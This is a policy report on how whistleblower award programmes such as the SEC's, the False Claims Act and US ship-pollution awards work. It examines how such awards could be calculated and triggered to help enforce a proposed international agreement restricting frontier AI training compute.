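# Bounty awards for reporting violations of an international AI agreement

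## How award programmes work and what an AI agreement would ask of them

A whistleblower award, or bounty, is money that a government pays to a person who reports a violation of its laws, usually someone inside the organisation responsible. The award is normally a percentage of the sanction, meaning the fine or illegal profits that the violator has to hand over. The United States runs large award programmes for securities fraud, commodities fraud, tax evasion and fraud against the government. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts payments from the securities programme alone at more than $2 billion since 2010.

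Researchers who want an international agreement limiting AI development have started to ask whether awards could help enforce it. Awards are an awkward fit because the violator might be a state, and the person who knows about the violation might be a well-paid engineer living under that state's laws.

No agreement of this kind is in force as of December 2026. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a full draft of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but conceded that the political will for it did not exist. The US award programmes, by contrast, have operated for years.

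### What an agreement might prohibit, and who would know

The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that wants to halt progress towards AI far smarter than humans. The draft would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are tight. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already public in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed maximum.

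The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. The draft bans some research into better training methods and better chips. Hiding chips, running an undeclared data centre and filing a false declaration would be violations.

A treaty body, the international organisation that checks compliance, would oversee all this. Each country would also need an implementing law, which binds its own companies and residents to the treaty's terms. A company that secretly trains an oversized model breaks its own country's law, and a regulator can fine it, but a government that runs such a project itself breaks the treaty, and probably nobody can fine it.

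Inspectors can check what a country declares, but they have much more trouble showing that nothing undeclared exists. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats this as a basic difficulty of the whole field. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect inspections to struggle with data centres hidden underwater or otherwise well concealed, and with training spread across many small clusters. Research is even harder to detect. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models had needed less than eight H100s' worth of computing power. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size.

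A good tip can also give inspectors grounds for a visit and help them choose the site. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) requires credible information first, and no country has to accept more than 20 a year.

Many people could supply this information. Baker and colleagues list the staff who would know about each type of violation. For a hidden data centre, they include AI engineers, the officials who ordered the project, construction crews, security guards, chip and power suppliers, and people in procurement, finance and legal departments. For a false declaration about a known facility, they include the researchers whose work was misdescribed and the engineers who fooled the monitoring equipment. To give a sense of scale, developers' published credits name 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for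 Google DeepMind's Gemini, and those lists probably leave out builders and suppliers.

The number of people who could report a violation may be shrinking, though. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Baker and colleagues reply that leaders, data-centre workers and people overseeing the deployed systems may well remain. That seems right for a large hidden facility, but it is much less reassuring for a small research project, which three or four loyal people might be enough to run.

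### One claim, from tip to payment

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, runs the programme that AI proposals borrow from most directly. Suppose an accountant at a listed company sends the SEC internal records showing that the company has invented revenue.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out two conditions that the tip must meet. The accountant must submit it voluntarily, before the SEC or certain other authorities ask about the matter. It must also contain original information, which means information that comes from the accountant's own knowledge or analysis and that the SEC did not already have.

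Next, the tip has to cause staff to open an investigation or help with one already under way. The SEC describes a whistleblower who helped with an existing investigation by explaining complicated transactions, identifying key witnesses and documents, and helping staff prepare subpoenas. The SEC will reject a claim if its enforcement staff never received the information or never used it.

If the case succeeds and the sanctions exceed $1 million, the SEC posts a public notice and the accountant applies for an award. Staff issue a preliminary determination, and the commissioners then grant or deny the claim in a final order.

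The percentage is between 10 and 30, and everyone who earns an award in the case shares it. It applies to the money the SEC collects, which is called the award base. If a court orders the company to pay $10 million and the SEC collects $8 million, the award is between $800,000 and $2.4 million. The accountant would probably get the higher figure, because under its rules the SEC presumes the full 30% when it expects the maximum award to be $5 million or less. The accountant could lose that presumption by giving only limited help, unreasonably delaying the report, taking part in the fraud or interfering with the company's internal reporting system.

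In bigger cases the SEC weighs the significance of the information, the whistleblower's help and the interests of law enforcement. It may pay a larger share when part of the violation happened abroad, where its staff have more trouble detecting it or gathering evidence, and this consideration would apply well to a treaty.

The SEC pays awards from the Investor Protection Fund, an award fund (a pool reserved for awards) financed by sanctions on violators. Winning an award does not guarantee payment. In one case from fiscal year 2025, the whistleblower had saved staff a lot of time and won the final order, but the SEC paid nothing because it had not yet collected any money.

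An AI agreement would need its own version of each step. Somebody must receive the tip without exposing the sender, somebody must confirm it, and somebody must have the authority to rule that a violation occurred. The agreement would also need another basis for calculating the award when the violator is a state that pays no fine.

### Four American models

The other three US models vary these terms. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and other derivatives, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects federal taxes, and the False Claims Act covers fraud against the federal government, such as billing it for work nobody did. The table gives the main terms of each programme's statute: the Dodd-Frank Act for the SEC and CFTC, section 7623 of the Internal Revenue Code for the IRS, and the False Claims Act itself.

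| | SEC | CFTC | IRS | False Claims Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | Breaches of securities law | Breaches of commodities and derivatives law | Underpayment of tax | Fraud against the federal government |
| Who brings the case | The agency | The agency | The agency | The whistleblower; the Justice Department may take over |
| Award | 10–30% of sanctions collected | 10–30% of sanctions collected | 15–30% of proceeds collected | 15–25% of the recovery if the government joins, 25–30% if it does not |
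| Minimum | Sanctions over $1 million | Sanctions over $1 million | Over $2 million in dispute; lower amounts can earn a discretionary award | None |
| Source of money | Investor Protection Fund | Customer Protection Fund | Money collected from the taxpayer | Money recovered from the defendant |
| Appeal | Federal appeals court, but not over an amount within the 10–30% range | Federal appeals court | US Tax Court | Federal appeals court, as in other civil suits |

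The SEC and CFTC pay awards from standing funds, while the other two programmes pay them from the money each case brings in. In all four, the money ultimately comes from violators.

The False Claims Act differs from other award programmes in that the whistleblower can sue. In a qui tam suit, a private person, called the relator, sues on the government's behalf in return for a share of the recovery. The relator files the complaint under seal, so the defendant does not see it while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join. If the department declines, the relator can continue alone. Somebody who tips off the SEC does not have this option and gets no award if the agency does nothing.

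That independence has exposed the model to constitutional challenge. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer and related companies, alleging that they gave Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme, false diagnosis codes to obtain higher payments. The government declined to join the case, and she continued without it. In 2024 a federal district court in Florida ruled that the qui tam provisions violated the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which governs how the United States appoints its officers. The judge reasoned that a relator is such an officer and that nobody had properly appointed Zafirov.

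On 1 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit unanimously threw out that ruling. According to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026), the court reasoned that a relator, unlike an officer, does not hold a continuing position. A relator's role ends with the case, and no successor can take the case over. The relator is paid a single share that depends on winning and receives no regular salary from public funds.

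The court did not decide whether relators exercise significant authority, the other half of the test for an officer. It also sent two further arguments back to the district court, based on the clauses that vest executive power in the President and require the President to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Both arguments claim that relators wield executive power without enough presidential control, and neither depends on whether relators are officers. Three Supreme Court justices have invited scrutiny of the question, and Morgan Lewis expect it to reach that court soon.

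Under an AI agreement, qui tam suits could let an engineer take a developer to court even when the regulator would rather protect a national champion. However, the government can ask a court to dismiss such a suit, and a suit brought in the government's name is little use against that government's own secret project. A US implementing law that allowed qui tam suits today would also face the unresolved argument over whether they are constitutional. An SEC-style programme avoids that argument because the agency keeps control of the case.

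### What the treaty proposals offer whistleblowers

Article X of MIRI's draft offers "protections, incentives, and assistance" to people who report violations in good faith. To protect them, countries would have to prevent retaliation of any kind, from dismissal to imprisonment, against whistleblowers, their relatives and their close associates. Non-disclosure agreements would not bind anyone making a protected report. Countries would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, issue travel documents and arrange safe transit.

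For incentives, Article X specifies no award, percentage or fund, and no procedure for claiming an award. The same is true of the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Scher and colleagues discuss payment only in their commentary on the draft agreement. Their notes on Article IX suggest that states could offer "asylum and financial incentives" to whistleblowers. In the notes on Article X, they present payment as a possible modification but warn that it "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries". The concern is legitimate, but the draft is already open to much of the same criticism, because a country that promises asylum and safe transit to a rival's officials is inviting them to defect whether or not it also pays them. The objection is also much weaker when a government pays its own residents for reporting a company that broke the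 implementing law.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in earlier work from MIRI titled *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe whistleblower programmes with asylum guarantees and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, but they do not include payment. They rate the idea highly feasible and think countries could have it ready in under a year. That looks optimistic, especially for the channels, given how closely a state can watch the staff of a secret project.

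Baker and colleagues are more concrete about both problems. To protect the channel, they propose that a country regularly send relevant employees to a building secured by the other side's inspectors, so that a visit doesn't identify anyone as an informant. They list financial rewards among the possible incentives, pointing to the SEC, CFTC and IRS programmes. Because rewards could also tempt people to invent allegations, they suggest paying only when someone can confirm the report independently.

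That rule is sensible, but it would be awkward to apply under MIRI's draft, where a challenge inspection needs consensus on an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of its own territory, which would be the most direct way to confirm a tip. The website version requires only a majority, but on a council of two that still means both members must agree. An award rule would therefore have to accept other proof, such as satellite images or intercepted communications. Otherwise, honest whistleblowers would go unpaid because the accused country had blocked the inspection.

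Scher goes furthest on payment, calling the SEC programme "a direct model" for rewarding reports of secret AI projects and adding asylum for families. The passage is only a few sentences long and does not explain what the 10–30% would apply to if the secret project belonged to a state. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues that an international programme could deter countries from cheating by making discovery more likely. It identifies only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI. Scher wrote or co-wrote both MIRI reports and the 2026 paper, and is one of the Harack report's many authors, so the literature is less varied than a list of titles suggests.

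That report is the most sceptical. Harack and colleagues consider a scheme much like Baker's, with regular trips to a neutral facility and perhaps permanent sanctuary in a third country for whistleblowers and their families. They do not discuss payment there. They object that a determined state has too many ways around any such scheme. It can hide the violation from everyone who makes the trips, staff the project with loyalists, or privately threaten people's relatives. They conclude that whistleblower programmes can help in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but assume that such programmes will not work for militaries or secret government projects.

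Baker and colleagues concede much of this, writing that it is unclear whether any incentives could overcome a major state effort to select loyal staff and keep each of them from learning about the rest. An award can persuade someone who knows about a violation and is able to report it. It has no effect if the state never lets an engineer near an inspector, and it may not be enough to persuade an engineer whose family the state can still reach.

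## What an award is calculated from when a treaty is breached

All four US programmes pay a percentage of money that the government has collected. This works well when the violator is rich and the government can make it pay. In 2016 Merrill Lynch, the brokerage arm of Bank of America, paid $415 million to settle an SEC case over its use of customers' cash. Two years later the SEC paid three whistleblowers $83 million, 20% of the settlement. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, uses the case to argue for a similar programme against chip smuggling.

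Under the same formula, a whistleblower receives nothing when the government collects nothing. The SEC granted a whistleblower an award on 30 September 2025, for example, but made no payment because the government had collected no money. The whistleblower may still be paid if the SEC collects later.

An SEC case sometimes produces no money on which to base an award, but under a treaty this would be the usual result whenever the violator is a state. Other governments can respond to a secret state project with economic sanctions, trade restrictions or threats, none of which produces money from which to take 10%. An award is much easier to calculate when a company breaks a law implementing the treaty, although it still depends on how that law sets the fine.

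### When a company breaks the implementing law

The closest thing to an award programme for AI hardware is a bill in the US Senate, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the restrictions. The bill would let the department pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines it collects because of their information, out of a fund that those fines supply. The percentage would depend on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was.

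One stated purpose of the bill's award programme is to reward tips that lead to forfeiture, in which the government takes property connected with the violation. Oddly, though, a whistleblower qualifies for an award only if the tip leads to a fine, and the award is a percentage of that fine alone. Someone whose tip let agents seize a warehouse full of smuggled chips from a company that then disappeared would apparently get nothing. An AI agreement would need to emphasise seizures over fines, because getting the chips under control matters far more than the fine.

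A House version calculates awards from the same base. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Kean of New Jersey submitted in June, would require the department to pay awards that the Senate text only permits, but the fine would have to exceed $1 million.

The bill has wide support but was not yet law in mid-2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) approved Kean's original bill by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April, and the Senate passed its version by unanimous consent on 20 May. Later that month wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a page tracking the bill, listed it as "held at the desk" in the House, meaning the House had received it but not referred it to a committee. Kean's June text was meant to attach the programme to the annual defence bill, a common route into law for smaller measures. But in July *Chips bills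 poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the office of Senator Banks, listed three other chip measures expected in the Senate's defence bill and not this one.

Awards under the bill could be large, because BIS can impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction. According to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), at least eight Chinese smuggling networks have carried out transactions worth more than $100 million each. The maximum fine on a $100 million shipment would be $200 million, and the award would be $20–60 million.

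Grunewald's own example is larger. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, reportedly made enough silicon for Huawei to assemble more than a million Ascend 910C AI processors. Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion. Grunewald estimates that an insider who reported the violation could have earned more than $150 million, even if TSMC had made only half of the chips by the time of the report. This appears to be 30% of half of $1 billion. That is close to a best case, since the minimum rate would give $50 million. Both figures assume that BIS would have imposed and collected the penalty.

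Penalties are usually much smaller in practice. Grunewald puts the median annual penalty total since 1996 at $13 million, adjusted for inflation, so even at 30%, all the awards from such a year would come to $3.9 million. Many smugglers are small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. If a reseller has no presence in the United States, BIS may need a foreign government's help to fine it, and the reseller may be unable to pay. Grunewald considers this the most serious drawback but still expects the programme to be worthwhile, because companies such as TSMC have a lot to lose in the United States.

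Fines under existing AI laws are too small to support awards on this scale. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law provides awards for whistleblowers. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If awards were the usual 10–30% of the fine, the maximum fine would yield $100,000–$300,000 for a violation of SB 53 or a first violation of the RAISE Act, and $300,000–$900,000 for a later violation of the RAISE Act.

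The SEC's rules and Kean's text both allow an award only when the penalties exceed $1 million. A single fine under California's law can't exceed that amount, so a country that combined the SEC's rules with California's fines would pay nothing for most reports. Whoever writes an implementing law therefore has to set the fine and the award together.

Tying the fine to the value of the hardware, as export law does, works for hidden data centres but badly for other breaches. An H100 does very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft agreement takes about 700,000 chip-hours, which cost about $1.4 million at $2 an hour. A fine of twice that cost would produce an award of no more than $840,000 for exposing one of the most serious violations in the agreement. Reporting a banned research project on eight chips would earn almost nothing,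 even though inspectors are least likely to find that kind of breach without help.

A fine based on the company's revenue avoids this problem. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, and an award of 10–30% of that is $30–90 million, whether the violation involved eight chips or 80,000. Revenue is a poor base for fining a shell company set up to own a secret cluster, so the law would probably need to allow fines based on revenue or hardware value, whichever is larger.

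Hardware-based fines also reward whistleblowers for waiting. Suppose an engineer learns of a hidden cluster when it has 1,000 chips worth $30 million. The maximum fine is $60 million. If the engineer waits until the company has 10,000 chips, the maximum fine and the award are both ten times as large. The SEC tries to discourage waiting by cutting awards for unreasonable delay, which it did eight times in fiscal year 2025. An AI programme would need a stricter rule, perhaps one that bases the award on what the company planned to build rather than what it had built by the time of the report. The chips bill already covers attempts and conspiracies, so a whistleblower wouldn't have to wait for a shipment to leave before reporting it.

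### When the violator is a state

Even a secret government project has suppliers, and other countries can fine some of them. The US Treasury's award programme is relevant here because it rewards people who report breaches of US economic sanctions or money-laundering law, and the Treasury has proposed detailed rules for it. Under 31 U.S.C. § 5323, awards are again 10–30% of the money collected, in cases where monetary sanctions exceed $1 million. The calculation excludes forfeited property.

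If other countries responded to a breach with economic sanctions, a bank that moved money for the secret project or a trader who bought its chips could be liable for a large fine. An employee of that bank or trader could then claim an award in the ordinary way, without any new theory of what a state owes for a breach. But this rewards people who know about the suppliers, and leaves out an engineer inside the project who knows what the chips are for, because nobody the engineer could report can be made to pay.

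None of the treaty proposals described so far sets a base for calculating that engineer's award. The simplest option is a fixed schedule that would list an award for each type of breach, with more for an undeclared data centre than for a false declaration, and more still for an illegal training run. The engineer could look up the amount before taking any risk, and the award would not depend on whether the state paid anything.

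Award amounts are hard to set because there is no market in reports of secret training runs. Amounts written into a treaty would also go out of date as chips became cheaper and engineers' salaries changed, so some body would have to revise them. A schedule with tiers brings back the incentive to wait. If the award doubles at 1,000 chips, a person who knows of 900 has a reason to delay reporting for a few weeks. A few broad tiers would be better than many narrow ones because they create fewer thresholds to wait for.

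An award could be a share of the value of the confiscated chips, which would grow with the size of the breach and would not require a fine. US customs law has a similar rule. Section 619 of the Tariff Act of 1930 allows awards of up to 25% of the net proceeds from forfeited goods, or up to 25% of their appraised value if the government destroys them or keeps them for official use. An AI agreement would need the appraised-value option, because selling the chips to the highest bidder might defeat the agreement's purpose. Section 619 also caps awards at $250,000 per case, and copying that cap would remove most of the incentive to report.

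The approach has a weakness when a state owns the chips, because someone has to confiscate them first. A state that has hidden a cluster from inspectors is unlikely to hand it over just because they find it. It might agree to move the chips into a monitored facility while keeping ownership. The award rule could treat that as confiscation and appraise the chips, but the money for the award would have to come from elsewhere. If the violation is a false declaration or banned research, there may be no chips to value.

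The remaining option, and in principle the best, is to pay what the information was worth to the countries that received it. Suppose those countries would pay an amount *L* to be certain of finding a particular violation. If the tip raises their probability of finding it from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the tip is worth (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L*. A report of something satellites had already nearly found therefore earns little, while exposing a small research group that nobody suspected can earn a great deal.

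Nobody can measure these quantities well, and governments would disagree about *L* by orders of magnitude. Intelligence agencies would also be reluctant to tell a claimant how close they had been to finding the site. A panel would have to judge the information by criteria like those in the chips bill and choose a figure within some range. That is workable, but the engineer can't know the figure in advance, which is a serious drawback when the risk is prison or worse. It makes most sense to use the value of information to adjust a scheduled award, with a published minimum that the panel cannot go below.

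### What event releases the money

When an award is a share of a fine, collecting the fine is a convenient trigger for paying the award, because by then a regulator or court has decided that a violation occurred and there is money to share. A scheduled award or a payment for information doesn't depend on collecting a fine, so the rules have to specify what triggers payment.

The earliest point at which a programme could pay an award is when it accepts the tip. Under the Senate's chips bill, the Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if it is, open a formal investigation. No award would be due at that point, and a treaty programme should not pay a full award then either, because a well-made forgery might also look credible after 60 days. This risk does not rule out a small up-front award.

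An inspection gives much better evidence, because inspectors can count the chips and confirm that nobody declared them. Their findings would be a natural trigger for a scheduled award, and if the award is a share of the chips' value, the count would provide the number of chips to appraise. An inspection also comes reasonably soon after the tip. But a state can refuse the inspection, or delay it while the equipment is removed, and the whistleblower can't control either.

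When a state refuses an inspection, the claim should stay open until other proof, such as purchase records, power data or a second independent witness, confirms it. The refusal itself should not count as confirmation, because states have sites that they would refuse to open for reasons unconnected with AI. If it did, anyone could claim that a data centre lay beneath a missile base and then collect when the government turned inspectors away.

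A formal finding by the treaty body is the most authoritative trigger for an award, but probably the worst one for an individual claimant. If the Executive Council in MIRI's draft had to declare a breach by consensus before the programme paid anyone, the accused state could veto the award as easily as it could veto an inspection. Its representative would also expect to see the evidence, which may reveal who supplied it.

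Existing treaties have dealt with part of this problem. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it, and neither the accused state nor the state that requested the inspection may vote. The rule works on a council with dozens of members. On a council of two, it would leave nobody to vote. If only the accused had to withdraw, its rival would decide alone, and few people would regard that decision as a finding.

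The better solution is to have a small panel of technical and legal experts, rather than the council, decide on awards. The panel would include no nationals of the accused state or its main rival. It could see the evidence in confidence and decide only whether the reported breach more likely than not happened. If it found that the breach probably happened, the award would be paid. This finding would not declare the state in breach, authorise economic sanctions or require any government to act, so the accused state would have less reason to fight it and the panel could use a lower standard of proof than the council. Some whistleblowers would be paid for breaches that the treaty body never officially recognised, which is embarrassing but better than letting the violator decide whether to reward the person who exposed it.

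### A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips

Suppose an engineer reports an undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips, each worth $30,000 and about as fast as an H100. The hardware is worth $300 million. The cluster is 625 times the size that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities, and it could complete a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about three days.

Two of the methods need invented numbers. For the fixed schedule, we assume that it pays $10 million for reporting an undeclared cluster of this size. For the value of the information, we assume that the countries enforcing the agreement would pay $100 million to be certain of finding the cluster, and that the tip raised their chance of finding it from 40% to 90%. The tip is then worth $50 million to them. If they pay the engineer 10–30% of that, the award is $5–15 million.

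| Basis of the award | A company owns the cluster | A state owns the cluster | Payable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–30% of a $1 million fine, the cap in SB 53 | $100,000–$300,000, or nothing if sanctions must exceed $1 million | Nothing | The regulator collects the fine |
| 10–30% of a fine of twice the chips' value | $60–180 million | Nothing | The regulator collects the fine |
| 10–30% of the value of confiscated chips | $30–90 million | Nothing, or $30–90 million if the state gives up the chips | Authorities take control of the chips |
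| Fixed schedule | $10 million | $10 million | An inspection or the panel confirms the breach |
| 10–30% of the value of the information | $5–15 million | $5–15 million | The panel confirms the breach and values the tip |

The same report on the same cluster can earn the engineer anything from nothing to $180 million. The top figure requires a company that can pay a $600 million fine. If the owner has only $50 million, the award falls to $5–15 million, and if the owner is an empty shell company, the engineer gets nothing. Confiscated chips are a more dependable basis for an award when the owner has no money, because the hardware is still in the building, but they lose value quickly. If an appraiser uses a second-hand price of $15,000 a chip, the award based on them drops to $15–45 million.

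In the state's case the first two methods fail completely, although a supplier may still be worth reporting. If a foreign reseller had illegally exported 2,000 of the chips, worth $60 million, BIS could fine it up to $120 million, and under the chips bill the person who reported it could receive $12–36 million. That person could earn more than the engineer who revealed the whole project would under the $10 million schedule. This strange result is a reason to set scheduled awards for state projects well above $10 million.

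The information could be worth more or less when the cluster's owner is a state. Governments hide things better than companies, so the chance of finding the cluster without a tip might be 10% instead of 40%. They can also obstruct confirmation, so the tip might raise that chance only to 60%. The gain is still 50 percentage points, so the award is unchanged if the stakes are the same. But the stakes are likely to be higher than $100 million if the project is military.

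An engineer deciding whether to report would also discount each figure by the chance of receiving it. If the engineer sees a one-in-ten chance that a regulator imposes the full $600 million fine on the company and collects it, an award at the 10% minimum is worth $6 million on average. A scheduled award of $10 million that the engineer expects to receive seven times in ten is worth $7 million, and the payout varies much less. For companies, an implementing law could use both methods, guaranteeing the scheduled amount once the panel confirms the breach and adding a percentage if the regulator later collects a fine. For states, only the schedule gives the engineer a known figure that does not depend on the violator handing anything over.

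## Awards that already enforce treaties on ship pollution and wildlife trade

Since 1993, US courts have granted awards to people who report violations of MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, under the US law that implements it, the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships. Most of the cases come from foreign sailors, often reporting foreign companies, which is close to what an AI agreement would need. Courts grant these awards in about three cases a year. Two wildlife laws with similar provisions have produced far less money.

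### How the United States punishes dumping on the high seas

Oily water collects at the bottom of a ship's engine room. MARPOL requires the crew to clean it before pumping it overboard and to record each discharge in an Oil Record Book. Cleaning takes time and money, so some engineers fit a "magic pipe" that carries the waste around the filter and into the sea. They usually do this in international waters, where the United States has little power over a foreign ship. But bringing a false record book into an American port is an offence, and prosecutors usually charge that instead of the dumping.

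The U.S. Code's *Penalties for violations* makes a knowing violation of the ship pollution rules a felony and lets the judge award up to half of the fine, with no minimum, to the person whose information led to the conviction. That maximum is higher than the SEC's 30%, but the award can come only from the fine for the pollution offence. Companies often plead guilty to obstruction of justice as well, and fines for that offence can't fund the award. In a case against the operators of the tanker PS Dream, the penalty was $2 million, but at most $500,000 of it was available for awards, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

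The law also gives the government a good way to collect from a foreign company. The ship itself is liable for the fine, and once officials have reasonable cause to suspect a violation, they can refuse to let it leave until the owner posts a bond. The owner has a strong reason to post one because an idle ship earns nothing, and the bond secures the fine before trial. BIS has no asset that is as easy to hold when it pursues a chip reseller in Malaysia.

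### One sailor's award, from Baltimore harbour to the final order

Salvador Lopez, a sailor from the Philippines, joined the crew of a new ship, the Aquarosa, at a Chinese shipyard in June 2010. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Bench Decision Re: Whistleblower Award* (2016), Lopez saw the chief engineer dumping waste through a magic pipe as the ship sailed via Singapore, Brazil and the Netherlands. He took photographs to show US authorities when the ship reached an American harbour.

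The Aquarosa arrived in Baltimore on 19 February 2011, and Coast Guard inspectors came aboard the next day. Lopez handed them a note saying he had something secret to tell them. He showed them pictures on his phone, pointed out the tools and places the engineer had used, and drew diagrams. He later gave investigators a notebook, documents and about 300 photographs.

In March the court appointed a lawyer for Lopez, and the lawyer obtained limited immunity for him so that he could keep cooperating. Prosecutors then told Lopez and his lawyer that they were considering Lopez for an award. The decision does not establish whether Lopez knew about awards when he took the photographs.

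The chief engineer pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice and went to prison for three months. The ship's owner, Aquarosa Shipping, and its operator, Efploia Shipping, each pleaded guilty to four charges and paid $925,000 in fines, all of which were for false oil and garbage records. Prosecutors asked the judge to give Lopez a full half of the combined $1.85 million, or $925,000. Efploia argued for no more than $462,500.

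The judge found no legal guidance on how to set the award, so he looked at a list of earlier ones. In April 2016 he chose $550,000, about 30% of the fines, which he thought was enough to encourage other sailors to report. Lopez had already received $370,000 of it, but he did not learn the final amount until more than five years after his note. The judge refused to enforce the fee sought by Lopez's second lawyer, who wanted a fifth of the award. Lopez had given the Coast Guard his evidence before they met.

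Lopez received more than most whistleblowers. Among the earlier cases on the judge's list, the best-paid whistleblower in each typically received about $175,000. The highest individual award was $2.1 million, and the largest total was $5.25 million, shared by twelve people. Awards are often shared because several sailors may see the same pipe. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Order Concerning Statutory Award Payment* (2019) divided $1 million from a fine on Interorient Marine Services among eight people. One received $225,000, two received $150,000 each, two $125,000 each, and three $75,000 each.

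### How often crews report, and what happens to them

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, examined 100 prosecutions between 1993 and 2017 under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships (APPS) and credited 76 of them to whistleblowers, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (2018). Courts awarded 206 people more than $33 million, or about $164,000 each. Awards in the same cases averaged 28.8% of the money collected, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblowers are Crucial to Combating Ocean Pollution* (2018).

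The firm has an obvious interest in showing that awards work, but Justice Department officials gave a similar account to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Combating Wildlife Trafficking* (2018) reports their statement that most of their ship-pollution cases begin with tips from people seeking awards. Most prosecutions therefore seem to start with the crew. That doesn't mean crews report most of the dumping, since whistleblowers may account for so many cases simply because hardly anyone else can see what happens at sea.

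People who report violations can spend months in an American port city because prosecutors need them as witnesses. Lopez stayed in Maryland for eight months on full pay plus expenses, although some of his wages arrived late. Amir Ahmed, who worked on the tanker ETC Mena, waited longer. On 26 April 2016 he sent the Coast Guard in Texas a written statement, photographs and a video of the bypass in operation. Inspectors boarded the ship the same day and found the pump submerged in an oily tank. Ahmed was still in Texas in June 2017, when the U.S. Department of Justice asked the court to award him $250,000 in *The Government's Consolidated Motion for a Whistleblower Award* (2017).

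By law, any part of the fine that the court doesn't award to a whistleblower goes to the Abandoned Seafarers Fund, which can support sailors who stay in the country as witnesses. An AI programme could similarly use the rest of a fine to house engineers who can't go home during a case.

The Justice Department's motion also warns that a sailor who reports may lose a well-paid job and never work in shipping again. Lopez said he had been unable to find work at sea or in the Philippines, and blamed his age, his time away from shipping and his history as a whistleblower. The judge accepted that virtually every whistleblower under this law damages his career as a sailor, but considered Lopez's award adequate compensation. That statement is weaker evidence than a count of blacklisted sailors would be, but the judge had no reason to exaggerate the harm, having just refused to award the maximum.

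Cases can still take years. A sailor sent a social media message about the Gannet Bulker, a ship anchored off New Orleans, in March 2021, according to *Whistleblower Tip Leads to $1.75 Million Fine for Ship Manager*. The court sentenced the ship's manager in October 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Eagle Ship Management, LLC, et al*. The PS Dream case took about 20 months. The Department's *Shipping Companies Sentenced to $2M Criminal Penalty for Concealing Oil Discharge* describes how one sailor sent the Coast Guard videos of the discharge in January 2023 and another handed over a recording of an officer discussing it. The two companies sentenced in that case were foreign, one based in Dubai and the other in Turkey.

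### Why the wildlife laws pay so little

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) restricts trade in threatened animals and plants, and the Endangered Species Act implements it in the United States. The broader Lacey Act bans trade in wildlife taken in violation of American or foreign law. Importing an animal poached in another country can therefore be an offence in the United States.

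On paper, both laws are well suited to awards. Agencies can pay for information that leads to an arrest, a conviction, a civil penalty or the forfeiture of property. A whistleblower can therefore earn an award when officials seize the goods but never collect a fine. The Senate's chips bill apparently would not allow an award in that case. The agency chooses the amount, and there is no cap. Foreigners can also claim awards, but the agencies' policies exclude foreign government officials. An AI programme would have to drop that exclusion, because these officials are among the people most likely to know about a secret state project.

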